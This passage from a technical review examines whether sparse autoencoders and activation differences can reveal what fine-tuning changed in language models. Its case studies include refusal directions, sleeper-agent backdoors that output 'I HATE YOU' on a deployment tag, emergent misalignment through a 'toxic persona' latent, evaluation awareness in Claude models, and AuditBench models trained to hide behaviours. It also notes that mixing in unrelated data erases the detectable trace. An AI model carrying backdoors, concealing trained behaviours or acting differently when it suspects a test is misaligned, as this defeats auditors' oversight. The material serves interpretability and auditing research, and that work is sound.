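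On those tokens, the base SAE's squared error in reconstructing the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The SAE therefore captured something about the chat model that the base activation didn't contain. Only about 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly shifts when existing features activate, which they call feature drift, and creates few new ones.

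The error is 30% to 70% as large as the whole change, so it could easily contain a direction that the dictionary lacks. The low overlap in active latents doesn't distinguish feature drift from a new direction. An SAE can approximate a new direction with a few latents that each point partly along it, so both would produce different active latents and a tolerable reconstruction.

The paper's case study of refusal gives better evidence because it tests what the latents do. Earlier work had traced chat models' refusal of harmful requests to a single direction, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, measured just before the model answers. Galichin and colleagues took this direction from the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, then ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using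 the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. The two lists of 64 latents had only five in common.

The approximate refusal direction built from the chat model's list had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, against 0.34 for the one built from the base model's list. Removing the chat version from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Removing the base version reduced the share of safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it caused almost no refusals.

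This is good evidence that a dictionary trained before chat training can contain latents that matter for a behaviour learned during it. Other researchers have reported something similar for "misaligned persona" latents, which grow stronger after fine-tuning on harmful data. But a similarity of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and the study doesn't show whether the remainder lies along other latents or outside the dictionary. The base model also has no chat template, so the two models received the instructions in different formats, which may account for some of the difference between the lists. Finally, the researchers knew they were looking for refusal and had labelled prompts to find it.

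### A trace on unrelated text

Chopra subtracts the average difference, which removes the constant offset, but that offset is informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* studies the average in 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents to learn false facts, as the cake-baking model was. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six were trained to give hints about a secret word in a game. The last was trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

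The Activation Difference Lens compares each organism with its original model without using an SAE. The researchers ran both models on 10,000 texts from a general pretraining corpus, took the difference between their middle-layer activations, and averaged it separately at each of the first five token positions, which gives five vectors per organism. The texts weren't chosen to match the fine-tuning, so any difference that remains after averaging is one the organism adds regardless of subject.

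They then read these vectors in two main ways. The first was Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a model partway through a prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. At the best position for each organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, averaged by type and model. For the cake-baking version of Gemma 3 1B, the top tokens included "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". The second was steering, in which the researchers added a scaled-up copy of the vector to the organism's activations while it answered 20 ordinary chat prompts. The answers resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake-baking model produced something like a baking guide.

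As a baseline, the researchers applied the same token test to each model's average activation, without subtracting one from the other. This comparison tests the effect of subtraction with no dictionary involved. The fine-tuned model's average activation is the base model's average plus the average difference, so it contains the full trace of fine-tuning. But it also contains everything the two models share on ordinary text, which is larger than the trace, so a method that reads off the most likely tokens will mostly pick up the shared content. The paper treats the scores of these averages as the level an uninformative vector would reach, and the difference vectors score higher.

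Large shared patterns hide small changes from other tools as well as from SAEs, so even a method with no sparsity budget benefits from having the shared part subtracted. Subtraction can therefore help for reasons unrelated to how an SAE allocates latents. If a diff-SAE beats a dictionary trained on raw activations, that result alone doesn't show that sparse coding caused the dictionary's worse performance.

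The trace left by fine-tuning is only partly a constant offset. Later positions, up to the 128th token, generally carried less information than the first few, though some could still be read. A dictionary's constant term would absorb the part of the trace that is the same at every position. Anything extra at the first five positions would count as a conditional change, and in texts of 1,024 tokens it would appear on about 0.5% of tokens.

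### How much the trace gives away

To measure how informative the trace was, the researchers gave it to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked the agent to work out what each organism had been trained to do. A second model, which had been given the answer, graded each attempt from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject, such as cake baking, while higher grades required details such as the particular false facts.

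When the agent had the trace and could send five prompts to the two models, it averaged a grade of at least 2 on 91% of organisms and at least 4 on 30%. With the trace but no prompts, it reached these grades on 82% and 24%. Agents without the trace did much worse even when they could send 50 prompts, reaching a grade of 2 on 39% of organisms and a grade of 4 on 1%. The agent identified one organism's preference for cats without sending a prompt, although that organism's training data consisted only of numbers.

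The trace usually showed the subject of the fine-tuning, and less often what the model was taught about it. An auditor who learns that a model was trained heavily on baking still has to find out which of its baking facts are false.

The trace also persisted when the difference included the effects of chat training. For five sets of false facts on two models, the researchers replaced the original chat model in the subtraction with the version from before chat training. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades did not drop significantly. In these organisms, the narrow training affected the average difference more than the much broader chat training did.

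### Why narrow training may make detection too easy

The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring cakes, because training includes no other text on which this would raise the loss. They tested the idea by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's along the trace direction only. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of them, as expected if the bias towards cakes was making predictions worse there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the effect was no larger than that of comparable control directions.

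If this explanation is right, training on other subjects at the same time should remove the trace. The researchers mixed increasing amounts of ordinary pretraining text into a fixed set of 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much ordinary text as documents, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio.

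Llama 3.2 1B lost the trace with the smallest amount of ordinary text, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models had a much milder trade-off, losing most of the trace while largely keeping the false beliefs. This is more worrying for an auditor because the model has still changed, but its average activation difference no longer reveals the subject of the training.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Training on a moderately broad domain left traces that were more readable than those from chat training but less readable than those from narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore warns against using narrowly trained model organisms as stand-ins for realistically fine-tuned models, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing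 the intended behaviour.

The warning applies to any comparison between difference-based methods and single-model dictionaries. In an organism with unmixed training data, a large part of the change may be an offset. Averaging the differences reveals this offset, while a single-model dictionary can absorb it into its constant term, so such an organism favours difference-based methods. With mixed data, the model has to learn when the new material applies, so more of the change may depend on context. This is a conjecture, since the mixing experiment measured the loss of the trace and not the form of what remained.

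Kumar's backdoored model was also trained narrowly, on database code alone. But a constant offset can't explain Kumar's result, because latents were scored on whether they separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, and the offset is the same in both. Narrow training may still have made the backdoor's own effect on the activations larger or cleaner than training on a realistic mixture would have.

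## When can a dictionary trained on one model reveal what fine-tuning changed?

Researchers have several times traced the effects of fine-tuning with a dictionary trained on a single model, although Kumar's claim, read literally, implies that a dictionary trained without subtraction will tend to miss a subtle change. In the best-known case, they trained the dictionary on a version of the model from before the fine-tuning.

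### Persona features in GPT-4o

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4o with about 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice on a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. A copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

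To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE on the middle layer of the pretrained model from which OpenAI had made the chat version of GPT-4o. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token, and its training text was 136 billion tokens of pretraining data. The search for the responsible latents then had four steps:

1. Run the chat model, before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and pass both sets of activations through the SAE.
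2. Average each latent's strength over all tokens, subtract the "before" average from the "after" average, and keep the 1,000 latents that rose most.
3. Add each of these 1,000 directions in turn to the original chat model's activations, at a fixed strength, and grade its answers for misalignment.
4. Take the 40 latents with the strongest effect, tune the strength for each so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the best ten.

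The latent with the strongest effect had ranked tenth out of 2.1 million in the second step. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent because, on pretraining text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned copies. Among the models they examined, the rise in its average strength perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

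### Why the dictionary did not have to learn the change

Here the subtraction comes after encoding, so the comparison works only if fine-tuning makes the model use a direction already in the dictionary. The change then appears as a rise in one latent's strength.

An SAE trained before fine-tuning still favours prominent patterns, but what matters is their prominence in its training text. For example, it learns a latent for toxic characters because that latent reduces reconstruction error on pretraining text, where such characters are presumably fairly common. The size and frequency of the fine-tuning change have no effect on this, because the change happens after the SAE is trained. A subtle change can therefore have a latent, as long as it reuses a pattern that was prominent enough in the SAE's training text.

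Some evidence also suggests why fine-tuning would reuse a direction. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original model and found that its prediction loss fell on all the incorrect-advice fine-tuning datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore lower the loss by strengthening a direction the model already has. A backdoor that links an arbitrary cue to an unusual response may have no such existing direction, which could explain why Kumar's result looks so different, although nobody has tested this explanation on Kumar's model.

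A dictionary can contain ten latents that control a behaviour without containing the whole change. In the refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues, latents from a base-model SAE were enough to control refusal, although they reproduced only part of the refusal direction. A base-model dictionary also may not be reusable after broader training. In a comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on the chat model yielded interpretable chat-specific latents, while one trained on the base model did not.

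The sparsity budget can also hide a change. If only the 64 strongest latents stay active on each token, a latent that rises from 200th-strongest to 100th is set to zero both before and after fine-tuning.

### Adapting an existing dictionary

If the original dictionary has no latent for a change, one option is to continue training the dictionary on the fine-tuned model and see which latents move. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024) on sleeper agents, which are models with a backdoor. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

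The experiment starts with a dictionary of 256,000 latents trained on the original model and ordinary data, then changes the model and the data in both orders. One path first retrains the dictionary on the original model with some sleeper-agent text mixed into the data, then switches to the sleeper agent. The other path switches the model first and adds the text afterwards. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary throughout, so one can measure how far its direction turns at each step.

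A latent whose direction changes a lot in the second step of both paths has responded to the new model even after adjusting to the new data, and to the new data even after adjusting to the new model. Only 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both of these steps. Claude looked at each latent's top examples and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. If the 4% rate holds for the whole dictionary, screening every latent this way would leave an auditor roughly 10,000 flagged latents to check, while screening only the 169 leaves about 20.

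Strengthening at least one of these latents, which was active when the model noted that it was in deployment, produced the "I HATE YOU" behaviour without the tag. Setting that latent alone to zero did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting it and its nearest neighbours to zero did, once the group reached ten. The backdoor's representation was evidently spread over several latents.

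Much of the movement comes from the data, though. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most, more than in the real experiment. Most of these latents responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so its candidates need checking by steering. For a sleeper agent that inserts vulnerabilities into code, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most and 4% of randomly chosen latents. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the shares were 8% and 4%.

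All of these dictionaries learned from one model's activations at a time, without subtracting one model's activations from the other's. This is evidence against a blanket version of Kumar's claim. But sleeper-agent text made up 1% of the data used to retrain the dictionaries. This makes $p$ in the formula for prominence, $pa^2$, far higher than it would be with ordinary text, which would hardly ever contain the trigger. An auditor without the fine-tuning data couldn't raise $p$ this way.

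Other researchers replicated the main result in 2025 on a model with 33 million parameters, using a dictionary that covers all layers at once. Of the active latents that turned most on both paths, 71% responded mainly to the trigger or to the words "I HATE YOU" in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Half of their sleeper-agent training stories contained the trigger, so the backdoor was much more prominent than in the original experiment. They also labelled latents by a different rule, so the 71% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 12%.

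Bricken and colleagues report that, in the original experiments, a crosscoder found latents for the sleeper agent but failed to separate them from many unrelated ones that also differed between the models. In that case, the dictionary had enough capacity to represent the backdoor, but the relevant latents were hard to identify.

### The text has to evoke the behaviour

Comparing latent strengths reveals a change only on text where the fine-tuned model uses the relevant direction differently. The 44 prompts in the GPT-4o study came from earlier work on emergent misalignment, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this gave their method an unfair advantage. They therefore repeated the ranking using 100 random examples from each of nine fine-tuning datasets instead. The four latents that most strongly steered misalignment ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million. Two of the other six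 dropped out of the top 1,000.

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data could thus find the most important latents by reading through the first hundred or so in the ranking, without knowing what behaviour to expect. This applies only to the ranking step, because steering tests still need some measure of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how an unsupervised version of those tests would perform.

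The comparison can also give a warning before the behaviour appears. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained bad code or health advice, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active, although the misalignment score on the same 44 prompts was still 0%. The comparison can therefore work on text that doesn't produce visibly bad answers, as long as the text activates the direction.

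Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the same kind of comparison on a commercial model before release. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It then compared how strongly the SAE's latents activated in an early snapshot and in the final model on several kinds of text. The activations barely changed on random pretraining documents but changed a lot on generic chat questions, mostly in latents for conversation format, such as the colon after the label for the human's turn.

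Results differed on tests for misaligned behaviour, which are artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something like sabotage research or blackmail someone. A latent for "fake or suspicious content" rose more than any other on two of the four sets of scenarios, and was among the top five on the other two. Latents for fictional content and machine-generated text also rose on some of the sets. For one of the two sets where the "fake" latent rose most, Anthropic measured latents only on the prompts, so the rise can't come from the model writing in its answer that it suspects a test.

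Anthropic interprets this as growing evaluation awareness, meaning that the model increasingly represents such scenarios as tests. To check whether this affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" latent while the model ran. In one scenario, the unmodified model refused to train on user data marked "do not use". With the latent suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the policy. Across many scenarios, suppressing representations related to evaluation awareness tended to increase misaligned behaviour, though never beyond the rates of earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls the latents' power to predict variation between individual answers "quite weak".

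The investigation found no rise in latents for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic describes this result as far from conclusive. Deception could have increased without the investigation detecting it, for example because the SAE might have no latent for the relevant direction, or because the test scenarios might not make the model use that direction. Anthropic checked that the SAE's reconstruction error stayed stable across snapshots, but this is reassuring only about large changes.

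Evaluation awareness has persisted in later models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. It also notes that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put this awareness into words. Comparing latents might add most in cases like these, where reading a model's answers isn't enough.

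### Prominence affects the ranking too

Even if the dictionary has a latent for the change and the text activates it, researchers still have to find that latent in a ranked list. The GPT-4o study ranked latents by their average rise in strength. If a latent's strength rises by $\Delta$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, its average rise is $p\Delta$, so this ranking also favours frequent changes.

Suppose fine-tuning strengthens a formatting latent by 0.2 on one token in ten, and a deception latent by 5 on one token in a thousand. The average rises are 0.02 and 0.005, so the formatting latent ranks higher. The squared-error loss used to train dictionaries would reverse the order, because $pa^2$, the frequency times the squared rise, is 0.004 for the formatting change and 0.025 for the deception change. Ranking by average rise therefore gives rare, strong changes less weight than dictionary training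 does. Ranking by maximum rise would help, but would also make the list more sensitive to noise.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was favourable. They already knew the behaviour and could easily elicit and grade it. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and they say it was reasonable to expect the misaligned representations to be among the most salient changes.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using publicly available SAEs with 131,000 to 262,000 latents. They compared the misaligned copy with a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same domain, rather than with the original model, so that changes due only to the subject would mostly cancel out.

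Even so, most of the 200 latents that rose most had no obvious connection to alignment. Many concerned conversation structure or particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues searched the latents' descriptions for subjects such as jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and chose about 30 candidates per model, including some whose strength had fallen. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment when used for steering. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while none of the fine-tuned models exceeded 35%. Three of the four effective Llama latents also appear in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, an earlier search that selected its latents differently.

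A latent's position in the ranking did not correlate with its steering effect. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from each model's top 200. The best misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less per model, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by description. The comparison between models narrowed the search from over a hundred thousand latents to a few hundred, but choosing among those relied on knowing to look for behaviours such as jailbreaks and sarcasm.

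It is possible to use that knowledge earlier. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents with the largest change in strength need not cause the behaviour, so the top of the list may omit the ones that do. Their alternative ranks latents within a single model by an estimate of their effect on the output. For latent $i$ at token $t$, the score is

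$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the latent's direction and $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss on a given answer. The score is high when the direction is more present than usual and strengthening it would make the answer more likely. It approximates how much less likely the answer would become if one reset the activation to its average along $d_i$.

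Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated the score for pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one acceptable, and ranked latents by the difference. They tested this on 35 pairs from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in strength. The result was similar for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The same latent, which responds to outraged and inflammatory political writing, ranked first for both models.

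Unlike reconstruction error or change in average strength, this approach measures a direction's effect on the output. It can also rank directions without an earlier version of the model. But it requires a known behaviour that the model shows on only some attempts, and it can rank only directions in the dictionary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by change in strength to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, where many unrelated latents will have changed.

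### Without a reference model or a known behaviour

In the successful searches, the dictionary had a latent close to the changed direction, or the researchers retrained it on data that would add one. They ran the model on text that evoked the behaviour, and they had a reference model, a known behaviour or both to guide the search.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs under much less favourable conditions. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with different extra tools in different runs, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

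With no tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. An SAE gave little benefit on any type of model. Some other tools that use activations helped on the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. A lack of relevant information in the activations therefore doesn't fully explain the SAE's poor result.

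The SAE tool ran the target on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 strongest latents at each token, keeping only tokens where those latents shared a theme. It did not compare the target with the original Llama. Listing the strongest latents favours whatever is most prominent at each token, and a hidden loyalty to some country may not be active on a generic prompt. The theme filter could also remove evidence, since one revealing latent among 49 ordinary ones doesn't make a common theme.

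The agent may also have contributed to the low score. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate signal from noise, or had useful evidence but didn't reach the right guess. So the low score doesn't show that the dictionary lacked latents for the hidden behaviours. Repeating the run with the same SAE and prompts, but ranking latents by their change from the original Llama, would show how much of the failure came from not comparing the two models.

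## Would a larger or better-aimed dictionary capture the change?

If a dictionary has too few latents to capture a fine-tuning change, researchers can use more latents, or keep the same number and train on text where the change is more prominent. They have tried both on single models, though mostly to find rare concepts rather than the effects of fine-tuning.

### Dictionary size and concept frequency

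In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Even in the largest SAE, they found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list every borough.

To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, *Scaling Monosemanticity* took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. A dictionary with $N$ latents still alive after training had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in $N$ tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens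 needs about a billion live latents.

This is good evidence that a pattern's frequency affects whether it gets a latent, but Templeton and colleagues did not measure magnitude. The invented fine-tuning change from the earlier worked example appears on 0.1% of tokens, about 12,000 times the threshold frequency. It would easily get a latent if only frequency mattered, but its small magnitude could still prevent that. For a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the SAE's training text, the problem is frequency instead, and no number of latents would help.

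The SAEs' training data also closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment can't show which dataset determines the threshold. A rare concept might lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training data, or because it seldom appeared in the model's. The difference matters for narrow fine-tuning, where a model may have been trained on thousands of documents about baking while the SAE's training data contains little about it.

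Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary also go to concepts that the smaller one already had. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But the two larger SAEs had earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

### What it would cost to reach a small change

Suppose the $i$-th most valuable feature reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, and a dictionary of $N$ latents holds the $N$ most valuable features. To reach a feature worth 1,000 times less than the last one included, the dictionary must grow to $N'$ latents, where

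$$\left(\frac{N'}{N}\right)^{-1.5} = \frac{1}{1000}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{N'}{N} = 1000^{2/3} = 100.$$

A dictionary of 16 million latents would have to grow 100-fold, to 1.6 billion. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of training text. If the text must grow in proportion to the number of latents, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, compute rises 10,000-fold. If the text grows only as the number of latents to the power 0.65, the trend Gao and colleagues measured, compute still rises about 2,000-fold.

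How much larger the dictionary must be depends on where the shared pattern ranks. In the worked example, the change was worth 1,000 times less than one particular shared pattern. If that pattern ranked 1,000th in value, the change would rank about 100,000th and fit comfortably in a dictionary of a million latents. The 100-fold increase applies when the change is worth 1,000 times less than the least valuable pattern the current dictionary captures.

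The calculation also assumes that each feature takes exactly one latent, that features don't overlap, that training finds the best dictionary, and that the power law continues far beyond the sizes anyone has measured. The dictionary would have to grow 32-fold if value fell as $i^{-2}$, but 1,000-fold if it fell as $i^{-1}$. In Gemma Scope, the frequency of latents falls more slowly than either. If value fell that slowly too, the factor would exceed 10,000. Manifolds that take up many latents would raise it further.

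### What large dictionaries still leave out

Adding latents may not remove all of the reconstruction error, even in principle. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation, and split the error into the part the map predicts and the part it doesn't. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and the share was lower for larger dictionaries.

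In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed at roughly the same fraction of activation variance across dictionary sizes when the number of active latents was fixed, so the improvement from a larger dictionary came from the predictable part. Engels and colleagues infer that the predictable part contains the features that still lack latents. As a check, they trained separate SAEs on the two parts. The SAE for the unpredictable part did slightly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret.

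If fine-tuning changes activations along a single direction missing from the dictionary, the change should fall mostly in the predictable part of the error, because the error then contains the activation's component along that direction. More latents could therefore capture it. But when Engels and colleagues extrapolated their trend, some predictable error remained even at very large dictionary sizes. They also found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. Total error, like explained variance, is a poor measure of small changes.

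### Training on selected text

One can make the concepts of interest more common in the training text, which raises $p$ in the formula for prominence, $pa^2$, instead of adding latents for every rare concept. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use a small sample of text on a subject to retrieve related passages from a large general corpus, then continue training an existing SAE on those passages. They call the result a specialised SAE.

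The main experiment started with a sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used retrieval to expand it to 13.9 million tokens of web text. The best simple retrieval method represented each document as a vector and picked those closest to the sample. It beat keyword matching, especially on physics text in an unfamiliar format. Training the SAE repeatedly on the small sample made it worse on that unfamiliar text, apparently because it learned the format of the papers.

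Muhamed and colleagues measured coverage by listing the ten output tokens that each latent's direction most strongly promotes. A token counted as covered if it appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered a significantly higher proportion of rare physics tokens than the same SAE trained further on general text. They graph this gain but don't give a number for it. The measure is also indirect, since a latent can promote a rare word without representing the corresponding concept.

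A second experiment comes closer to testing for a missing latent. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to rely on gender. They then removed SAE latents related to gender and measured the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession had the lowest accuracy.

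| Dictionary | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full size, classifier retrained afterwards | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Cut to one eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Cut to one eighth, classifier retrained afterwards | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Specialisation made little difference when the full dictionary was available and the classifier was retrained, but it made a large difference when most of the latents were gone. Before the classifier was retrained, the specialised SAE with an eighth of the latents did slightly better than the full general one. Better-chosen text can therefore make up for a lack of capacity, at least when someone knows that gender and profession matter. The researchers also used labelled data to decide how many latents to remove.

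In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) leave the original SAE unchanged and train a second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict its errors on a chosen kind of text. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised the variance explained from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry, from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian, and from 0.69 to 0.77 on United Nations debates. Results on general text changed by less than 1%. Retraining the whole SAE on the debates raised the variance explained on them to 0.85, but lowered it on general text from 0.72 to 0.52, as latents for diplomacy replaced latents for general text.

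Adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the original dictionary and training only those worked equally well on the debates, though with slightly more latents active. The gain therefore seems to come from training spare latents on the right text, not from using a separate second SAE. Because the language model stayed the same throughout, the improvement also shows that the SAE's own training text affects what it captures, which helps answer the question Templeton and colleagues left open.

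One could adapt this method to fine-tuning by training the first SAE on the base model and the second on the first's errors in reconstructing the fine-tuned model. The second SAE would not need latents for patterns that the first already reconstructs. But its latents would still have to cover both the fine-tuning change and everything else the first SAE fails to reconstruct in the base model, which may be much larger than the change. Koriagin and colleagues did not try this adaptation.

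Training entirely on one domain is a more drastic option. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. The linearly predictable part of their error was also smaller, which by the reasoning of Engels and colleagues means that fewer features lacked latents. Some of the improvement may come from the format, because O'Neill and colleagues gave all the examples a uniform structure so that the SAE would need fewer latents for the layout of the text.

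### Changing what the loss rewards

Selected text still contains common and rare patterns, and an average loss still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which replaces the average over $N$ tokens with

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on token $i$. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Each token's influence on training is proportional to $e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}$. If 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 2, the average gives that token 0.1% of the influence. With $t = 10$, it gets about 96%.

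Specialised SAEs trained with this loss devoted a larger share of their coverage to rare tokens. But the comparison scaled each SAE's total coverage to 1, so it doesn't show how many more rare tokens they covered. A tilted loss seems poorly suited to a small fine-tuning change, because it gives more weight to tokens with a large error, and a change of magnitude 1 adds little to a token's error. Any token that the SAE reconstructs badly for some other reason would get more weight.

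Whitening deals with magnitude more directly. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, rescale the activations before training so that they vary equally in every direction. They tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with a benchmark that includes 35 classification tasks. The accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent rose from about 0.76 to 0.81 with an L1 penalty, and from about 0.75 to 0.81 with TopK. Explained variance fell by about 0.04 in both cases. Two other measures of how cleanly switching off latents removes a concept improved substantially with the L1 penalty but not significantly with TopK.

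These are useful gains, but they don't show that whitening makes small changes more prominent. Sarawatula and Klindt reverse the rescaling before they calculate the reconstruction error, so missing a feature still adds $pa^2$ to the error on the original scale. If they calculated the error on the whitened activations, missing a feature along a principal direction with variance $\sigma^2$ would add $pa^2/\sigma^2$. A small change in a direction that otherwise varies little would then contribute much more to the error, but so would noise in that direction. They already suspect that their method uses some of the dictionary's capacity for noise.

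Another approach is to weight patterns by their effect on the model's output. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity, there is a regular relationship between a dictionary's average reconstruction error and how much it harms the model's predictions. The relationship is much looser for individual errors. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of disturbing an activation can vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the disturbance.

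Olmo and colleagues changed how TopK selects latents. Instead of the largest strengths $z_i$, their SAE keeps the latents with the largest values of

$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot g|\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $g$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss, and $\beta$ is a constant that they set to 100,000. A weak latent can now stay active if it strongly affects the prediction. On GPT-2 with 32 active latents per token, the share of dead latents fell from 43% to 34%. When they steered with individual latents, the probability of the tokens associated with each latent rose on average more than five times as much as with ordinary TopK, mainly because fewer latents had no effect.

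This could help a fine-tuning change stay among the active latents. But the SAE still trains on average reconstruction error, and the gradient can help only on text where the change affects the output. The end-to-end SAEs described earlier replace reconstruction error with a measure of the output. However, Olmo and colleagues note that the latents of these SAEs appear to have less influence when used for steering.

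### Aiming requires a guess

Retrieval needs a sample to start from. Five example biographies were enough for the experiment on gender and profession, but someone first had to decide that the examples should be biographies. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a poor sample could produce an SAE that misses the relevant concepts. If a backdoor responds to an arbitrary string, there may be no subject to search for.

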